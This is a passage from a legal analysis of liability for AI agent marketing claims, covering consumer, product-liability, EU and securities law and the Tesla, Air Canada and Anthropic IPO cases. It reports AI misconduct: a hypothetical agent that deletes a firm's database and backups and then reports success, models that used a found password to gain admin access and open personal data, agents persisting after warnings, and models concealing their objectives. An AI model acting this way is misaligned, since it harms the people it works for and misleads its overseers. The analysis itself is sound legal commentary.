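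The usual remedies are a refund and an order to stop the advertising. A refund would suit someone who paid $20 a month for an agent that didn't work, but it would do little for a company that lost its records. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act lets buyers recover wider losses, but only if they bought the product for personal or household use, so a bicycle shop owner who bought an agent to order stock couldn't sue under the Act.

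Small losses are worth suing over only if many customers can join together, so the rules on disputes may matter more than the caps. OpenAI's individual users give up class actions unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, though they can still go to small claims court. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar cases, OpenAI's rules group them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator. Anthropic's and Google's consumer terms have no arbitration clause, so a class action over a misleading autonomy claim would be easier to bring against either company.

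Competitors, but not customers, can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law. A competitor must prove that an advertisement contained a false or misleading statement of fact, and that the statement was material and hurt the competitor's sales or reputation. Courts generally presume that a literally false statement deceived people, but a competitor challenging a statement that is only misleading usually needs a survey or similar evidence of deception.

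Anthropic would be the obvious company to challenge OpenAI's "most intelligent" claim because its models beat Astra on one index, though a court might well call the claim puffery. A developer that sued would also risk a countersuit and have to hand over internal records about its own agents, which may discourage all developers from suing.

### When an agent causes physical harm

Someone injured by a product can sue its maker without having a contract with them. They usually have to prove that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused the injury. Many courts judge a design partly by how safely an ordinary user would expect the product to perform, and advertising influences those expectations.

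Product liability fits most agent failures poorly because it generally covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, not purely financial loss. Courts haven't settled whether deleted data counts as property. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product in a case over a teenager's death, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design. That ruling helps future claimants, but it came from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts.

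Outsiders whose systems an agent breaks into may also struggle to sue under hacking laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that these laws extend poorly to agents. The main federal law applies only if a person accesses a computer intentionally, and the developer may not have intended the break-in. A company in Hugging Face's position might do better to argue that the developer negligently failed to contain its agents.

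### How Tesla's marketing became evidence

Tesla's disputes are the closest precedent. The company sold driver-assistance software called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", while its manuals told drivers to pay attention and be ready to take over. A regulator, car buyers and crash victims have all used the difference between the names and the manuals against it.

The regulator was California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Tesla had advertised a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but its cars couldn't operate autonomously. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), an administrative judge found both product names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV agreed that Tesla had broken the law, but it put the manufacturing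 suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot".

Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, so it avoided suspension. The case ended with a change of wording, more than two years after the DMV made its accusations. But every buyer will see from the new name that the product needs supervision, whereas they might miss a warning in a manual.

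In August 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let Californians who had paid for Full Self-Driving sue as a class over Tesla's claim that their cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. Tesla sells directly to the public and does little traditional advertising, so Lin thought it reasonable to infer that these buyers had seen the claim on its website or elsewhere. Agent developers also reach many customers through their own websites. The class excluded buyers who had accepted Tesla's arbitration clause, and most of OpenAI's users have accepted a similar one.

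The largest award followed a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that Tesla blamed the driver entirely.

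The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the victims' lawyer argued in closing that Tesla's choice of the name "Autopilot" showed the company was willing to mislead people.

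The jury held Tesla liable for a defective design and inadequate warnings. Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation before the trial, but Tesla's marketing still helped the victims explain why a driver might look away from the road. An injured person may therefore be able to use a launch claim as evidence even if they never saw it and couldn't sue over it directly.

Tesla argued that the victims shouldn't have been allowed to bring up Elon Musk's past statements about autonomy, Hawkins reports in *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict*. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

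Tesla has influential supporters. The Chamber argues that the verdict would expand the law by requiring carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, also asked the court to reverse the judgment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia did too, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the verdict stands, the three states want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

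Juries don't always blame the marketing. Tesla won two trials in California in 2023 over crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot. After one trial, jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car couldn't drive itself.

### What carries over to software agents

A system card might protect an agent developer no better than the manuals protected Tesla. Plaintiffs could also use executives' remarks as evidence, unless the appeals court accepts Tesla's objection.

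An agent developer is in a weaker position than Tesla in one respect. Tesla could say that any driver knows they must watch the road, and the law required McGee to do so. No law requires a bicycle shop owner to watch an agent order brake pads, and developers advertise agents as able to work unattended. A developer that blamed a customer for not watching the agent would be blaming them for using the product as advertised.

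The other differences mostly favour developers. No agency licenses AI agents, so nobody can threaten to stop their sale as the DMV did with Tesla. A death is likely to move a jury more than a deleted database. Benavides and Angulo had no contract with Tesla, whereas the person an agent harms is usually the customer who agreed to the liability cap.

### Who answers for what an agent tells other people?

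A business that uses an agent may be the one that gets sued. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and another page on its site explained the policy correctly.

Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page was more accurate than another. That reasoning could hurt a developer whose launch post and system card disagree. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

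The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a business would find its reasoning hard to rebut. If a shop's agent promised a customer a refund, the shop would probably be liable for the promise. OpenAI's terms also make users responsible for what dots share, and require business users to cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sues OpenAI over their use of the service. The shop could therefore owe money to both its customer and OpenAI, while the amount it could recover from OpenAI remained capped.

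### The EU's new product liability rules

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats it as one, and this includes AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless.

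Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, as well as the product's foreseeable uses and ability to keep learning. A launch claim that an agent is safe to leave alone could therefore raise the safety standard the agent has to meet. According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which would weaken a defence based on a warning deep in a system card.

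The directive also deals with two of the biggest problems claimants face in the US. A company can't use its terms to exclude or limit liability to an injured person. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A developer might, for example, have to disclose how many unattended runs failed.

But the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. If an agent wiped a family's photo collection, the family could claim the cost of restoring it. A firm couldn't claim for the loss of its customer database, and a person couldn't claim if their agent merely overspent.

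Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. OpenAI launched dots in September, before that deadline, so the directive may cover them only if a later update changes them enough to count as a new product.

### A firm that loses its database

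Suppose a Californian company with ten employees rents out holiday cottages. The owner reads in an agent's launch post that it "completes database migrations overnight with no supervision", and the company subscribes for $500 a month. One Friday the owner gives the agent full access to the booking system to migrate its database, then goes home. The agent hits an error, deletes the live database and its backups, and reports that the migration succeeded. The company loses $80,000 in bookings and staff time.

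The developer's terms include an "as is" clause, an entire agreement clause, an exclusion for lost data, compulsory arbitration and a cap of 12 months' fees, or $6,000.

| Route | Main difficulty | Likely recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of warranty | The launch post is outside the written agreement | Up to $6,000 |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The cap probably applies | Up to $6,000 |
| Fraud | Proving that the developer knew the claim was false | Up to $80,000, and perhaps punitive damages |
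| State false-advertising law | The usual remedy is a refund | Up to $6,000 |
| Lanham Act | The company isn't a competitor | Nothing |
| US product liability | The loss is financial, and data may not be property | Probably nothing |
| EU directive, if the company were in Europe | Companies can't claim | Nothing |

The claim in the launch post is unusually helpful to the company's case because it is specific and the owner did exactly what it described. Most of the real launch claims compared earlier are vaguer or describe only what a model can do. Even so, every legal route except fraud leaves the company at least $74,000 short of recovering its losses.

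To prove fraud, the company would look first at the system card. If the developer had reported there that the agent destroyed data in 3 of 50 unattended migrations, the company could show that the developer knew supervision was necessary. The developer would reply that the other 47 migrations caused no such damage, and that nobody should give an agent access to their only backups. An arbitrator might accept both points and still find the words "no supervision" indefensible. If the company had a one-in-ten chance of recovering its full loss, the claim would be worth about $8,000, and legal costs could easily exceed that amount.

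The company would have had a much stronger position if, before signing, it had persuaded the developer to copy the sentence about unsupervised migrations into the contract and raise the liability cap for lost data. A ten-person business may not have the bargaining power to get either, but a bank might. If the developer had refused to include the sentence, the company would at least have learned that the developer was not prepared to be held to it.

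## Could investors sue over autonomy claims?

Investors could sue if a developer misled them about its agents and they lost money as a result. This became a practical question on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq after an initial public offering at $83 each, according to Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*. People who bought in the offering can sue over a false statement in Anthropic's offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They have little other power over its managers. A company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

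OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but has not published a prospectus. Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Private investors can sue for fraud, but they don't have the easier legal claim available to buyers in a public offering.

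### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus is the part that investors receive. Anthropic published its first version on October 26. A lawsuit would depend on the final version, in effect when the company sold the shares.

Risk warnings take up 93 of the 335 pages in the October version of Anthropic's IPO filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words of warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Some of the warnings about agents come from an earlier draft, which Reuters saw in September and Free Press Journal summarises in *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal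 Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) covers the warnings about misaligned models.

| Subject | What Anthropic told customers | What Anthropic told investors | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running time | Fable 5.2 can "run ambiguous engineering work for days" | Agents can run largely on their own for days | Free Press Journal |
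| Errors | Fable 5.2 "keeps itself honest on long runs" | An agent could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse | Free Press Journal |
| Supervision | Fable 5.2 improves machine-learning results "without much pushing" | Agents may work too fast for human reviewers to monitor | Mills |
| Alignment | Misaligned behaviour in the June models was "low" | Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so alignment may become harder to measure | Nolan |
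| Incidents | Nothing on the product page | Four models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Mills |

The two accounts agree about how long agents can run but differ in what they include about the consequences. In one incident Anthropic disclosed to investors, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

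The paired statements don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic was warning investors about what could happen and telling customers what the product can do. But the prospectus is much closer to Anthropic's system cards than to its advertising. A customer who read only the product page would miss facts that Anthropic considered important enough to tell investors.

Anthropic also told investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an agent causes harm. Nolan reports a related warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

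The filing also contains sales claims. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic said the model cut customers' costs per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. This shows how a product claim can move from a launch post into a document with much stricter legal consequences, although the figure isn't about autonomy.

### Two ways to sue

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a registration statement that misstated an important fact, or left out a fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Unlike the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully.

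Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under a 1934 law, bans fraud in connection with buying or selling shares. It can apply to statements in a launch post or an executive's interview if investors would be expected to rely on them. An investor who sues must prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
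| Statements covered | The registration statement | Any statement connected with trading in the shares |
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Buyers or sellers who relied on the statement |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Silence | A violation if the rules required disclosure | A violation only if it makes another statement misleading |
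| Damages | Measured from the offer price at most | The loss that the fraud caused |

Suppose someone bought 100 Anthropic shares at $83, and the price fell to $60 after it emerged that the registration statement had exaggerated what agents could do unsupervised. Under Section 11, the buyer could claim up to $2,300. If Anthropic proved that the exaggeration did not cause $10 of the $23 fall, the claim would shrink to $1,300. If the price stayed above $83, the buyer would have no damages to claim.

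In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Section 11 protects only people who bought shares issued under the misleading registration statement. Tracing shares to that statement becomes harder with time, because once employees and early investors start selling other shares on the same exchange, a buyer often can't tell which kind they own.

The main obstacle to a fraud claim is showing intent to deceive. Congress requires investors to allege facts that strongly suggest this intent before they can demand the company's internal documents. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 *Tellabs* decision, an explanation involving intent to deceive must be at least as convincing as any innocent one. Most of the launch claims compared earlier have a good innocent explanation, which is that the marketing and safety teams were measuring different things.

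Investors have an advantage over customers in proving reliance. If shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflects the company's public statements, so a shareholder doesn't need to have read the launch post. OpenAI's private investors can't use that presumption. They would have to show that they relied on a particular claim, and a fund investing billions would struggle to explain why it hadn't read the system card.

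### Half-truths, opinions and forecasts

Under either route, the statement must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important to an investment decision. Courts ask whether the missing or corrected fact would have significantly changed the total mix of available information. An agent that makes one unauthorised payment in a thousand tasks might ruin a customer without affecting its developer's share price. But if most businesses couldn't leave the agent unsupervised, that would matter to investors, because the company's growth depends on selling agents that save labour.

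In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the part of Rule 10b-5 covering misleading statements prohibits half-truths but not silence alone. An investor could call OpenAI's launch post for Astra a half-truth because it reports two 0% results on respecting limits but omits the 19% rate of persisting after a warning. A developer that published no results would be safer under this rule. Section 11 is stricter because the SEC's rules require a registration statement to cover the main risks of the investment and any trends the company knows could affect its financial results.

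The Supreme Court set a separate standard for opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case. It held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that investors would expect to hear. If a developer wrote "we believe our agents are safe to leave unattended" when nobody had tested them unattended, it could be liable even if it sincerely believed the statement.

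Anthropic's conclusion that its models haven't crossed the threshold for automated research is also an opinion. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. If a company put such an opinion in a registration statement and left out a credible outside finding against it, investors would have an argument under *Omnicare*. But METR published its finding before Anthropic's shares went on sale, so investors could take it into account.

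Forecasts are the easiest statements to defend once a company is public. A 1995 law created a safe harbour that generally protects a forecast if the company included meaningful warnings or didn't know the forecast was false. Congress excluded forecasts made in IPOs. The usual explanation is that a company going public has no record of public reporting to help investors judge its predictions. The safe harbour also covers only companies that already report to the SEC, so it doesn't protect predictions in Anthropic's launch posts from before the listing.

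A newly listed company still has some protection, because courts may dismiss an investor's claim over a forecast if the company included specific warnings with it. This gives Anthropic one reason to include 93 pages of warnings. Warnings don't excuse a false statement about the present, such as saying that an agent already works without human help.

### The closest cases

| Company | Claim | Alleged reality | Result |
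| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presto Automation | Its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | An SEC order in January 2025, with no fine |
| Nate | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contractors made the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero | Criminal charges against the founder in April 2025, and an SEC lawsuit |
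| Tesla | Its cars would soon drive themselves, more safely than people | The technology was less capable and less safe than Tesla suggested | A judge dismissed the investors' lawsuit in 2024 |

The Presto case is the closest to a dispute over a listed company's autonomy claims, because it concerned how often a person had to step in. The SEC also found that Presto had failed to disclose that the first version of its system belonged to another company. The SEC based its case partly on a rule that requires only negligence, whereas private investors suing for fraud would have needed to prove more. It imposed no fine because Presto had cooperated and was in poor financial condition.

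The case against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, shows that a false claim about autonomy can be securities fraud even if the developer never goes public. Saniger raised more than $40 million from private investors, and prosecutors allege that he kept the true automation rate secret even from most of the staff. If they can prove that, it would be strong evidence of intent. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a very different position, since their agents work and the companies publish many of the agents' failures.

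The Tesla lawsuit is a better guide to how a court would treat an exaggerated claim about a product that partly works. The judge treated some statements as protected forecasts and found that the investors hadn't adequately shown that the others were false or that Tesla knew they were. The car buyers suing over Full Self-Driving have got further, and California's consumer laws don't require them to prove what Tesla's executives knew.

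Tesla's investors were suing over statements made years after its IPO. A case against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods such as furniture, shows how much easier it can be to sue over IPO documents under Section 11. In 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss investors' claims that GigaCloud's IPO documents had exaggerated its use of AI in logistics. The investors still had to prove their case, but companies often settle at that point.

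### What lawyers mean by agent washing

Securities lawyers have begun to call this problem "agent washing". *Agent Washing*, by Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, applies the term to companies that call ordinary automation an agent or exaggerate how independently and reliably a real agent works. It also applies the term to companies that use real agents but fail to disclose their risks, such as errors, security holes and the need for human review.

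They consider agent washing riskier than vaguer boasts about AI because outsiders can test it more easily. It is hard to disprove that a model "assists with analysis", but if a company says its agent "reviews contracts", investors can ask how many it reviewed, how many it got wrong and how often a lawyer had to correct it.

The lawyers recommend that a company:

- agree on what "agent" means before using the word in public, so that engineers, marketing staff and investor relations all use it the same way
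- keep test results and deployment records to support any claim that an agent works reliably or with little supervision
- disclose important limits, especially where the agent handles confidential data or makes significant decisions
- avoid advertising more autonomy than its controls allow

On the last point, they advise companies not to market an agent as autonomous if it needs approval before sending anything to outsiders. OpenAI's dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, so describing them as "always-on agents built to handle everything" doesn't fit this advice well. Google's account of its overnight run fits much better, because the engineers disclosed that they had reviewed the agent's work and rejected most of it.

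The advice is sensible, but it comes from a firm that defends companies, and following it doesn't guarantee that a claim is fair. A company could define "autonomous" carefully in an internal document and still use the word in a launch post whose readers understand it differently.

### Would a candid system card help the company?

A system card helps a company more in a lawsuit by investors than in one by customers. Courts may assume that a share price reflects public information, but they don't assume that a customer who has never heard of the card knows what is in it. If the company has already published an agent's failure rate, it can argue that the share price took the weakness into account. Investors would then have trouble showing that the launch post inflated the price, or that the price fell when the truth came out.

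Courts accept this defence only if the company published the truth prominently enough to counteract the misleading claim, and one sentence deep in a technical report may not do that. But AI companies have unusually attentive readers. Mowshowitz, for example, went through Anthropic's prospectus within two days and regularly does the same with system cards. Investors would find it hard to argue that a weakness was hidden if such writers had discussed it at length.

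Publishing the card also makes intent to defraud less plausible, since a company planning a fraud would be unlikely to publish evidence against itself. Intent is irrelevant under Section 11, where the company can defend itself by showing that the particular buyer knew the truth. Few people who buy shares through an app have read about an agent's performance in a honeypot test, so in a Section 11 case the card would help mainly by persuading a court that the missing fact didn't change the total mix of information.

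The danger comes when a card and a claim appear at different times. Chandrasekhar and colleagues warn that plaintiffs can use later disclosures of limitations or incidents as evidence that earlier promises were false. If an executive tells investors in March that an agent needs no supervision, and the company publishes a card in May reporting that tests in February showed otherwise, investors can use the card to prove what the company knew in March. Publishing the card on the day of the launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, removes most of that danger.

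A card protects a company only on the facts it discloses. Share prices can't reflect information that was never public, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's review. If the redacted records contradicted something the company told investors, they would show that the company knew the truth when its shareholders did not.

Disclosing weaknesses therefore protects a company better against shareholders than against the FTC, which can cite a card as evidence that an advertisement was misleading whether or not the market had already taken the disclosure into account. Disclosure works best if the company repeats the most important weaknesses where investors will look.

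### When a company understates the risk

Investors may have a stronger case if a developer hid an agent's dangers than if it exaggerated the agent's abilities. News that an agent is a little less independent than advertised may not move the share price much, but a serious accident could. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. If a listed developer's shares fell after a similar attack, its shareholders would look for earlier statements that had made such an attack seem unlikely.

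General warnings might not protect the company. Facebook told investors in its 2016 annual report that misuse of its users' data could harm the business, although Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already misused some of it. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue over the warning because it presented something that had already happened as only a possibility. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic avoided much of this problem by reporting its models' break-ins alongside its warnings about what agents could do.

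Critics disagree about how candid Anthropic was overall. Mills calls the prospectus an unusually candid warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", treats alignment as an ordinary business problem and mentions existential risk only briefly. He also reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

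Anthropic's leaders have been blunter elsewhere. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but called the risk from current models low. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

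A shareholder could argue that the prospectus should have included those numbers. The argument would probably fail, because both men made their estimates public and Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that people inside the company share the concern. An incident or a bad safety test result that the company had not disclosed would be a much better basis for a lawsuit.

OpenAI will face the same choice if it goes public in 2027. If California's attorney general is right that the company has already lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a warning that it *could* lose control of one would repeat Facebook's mistake of describing something that had already happened as only a risk. Investors who sued over that warning in the offering document would not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead them.
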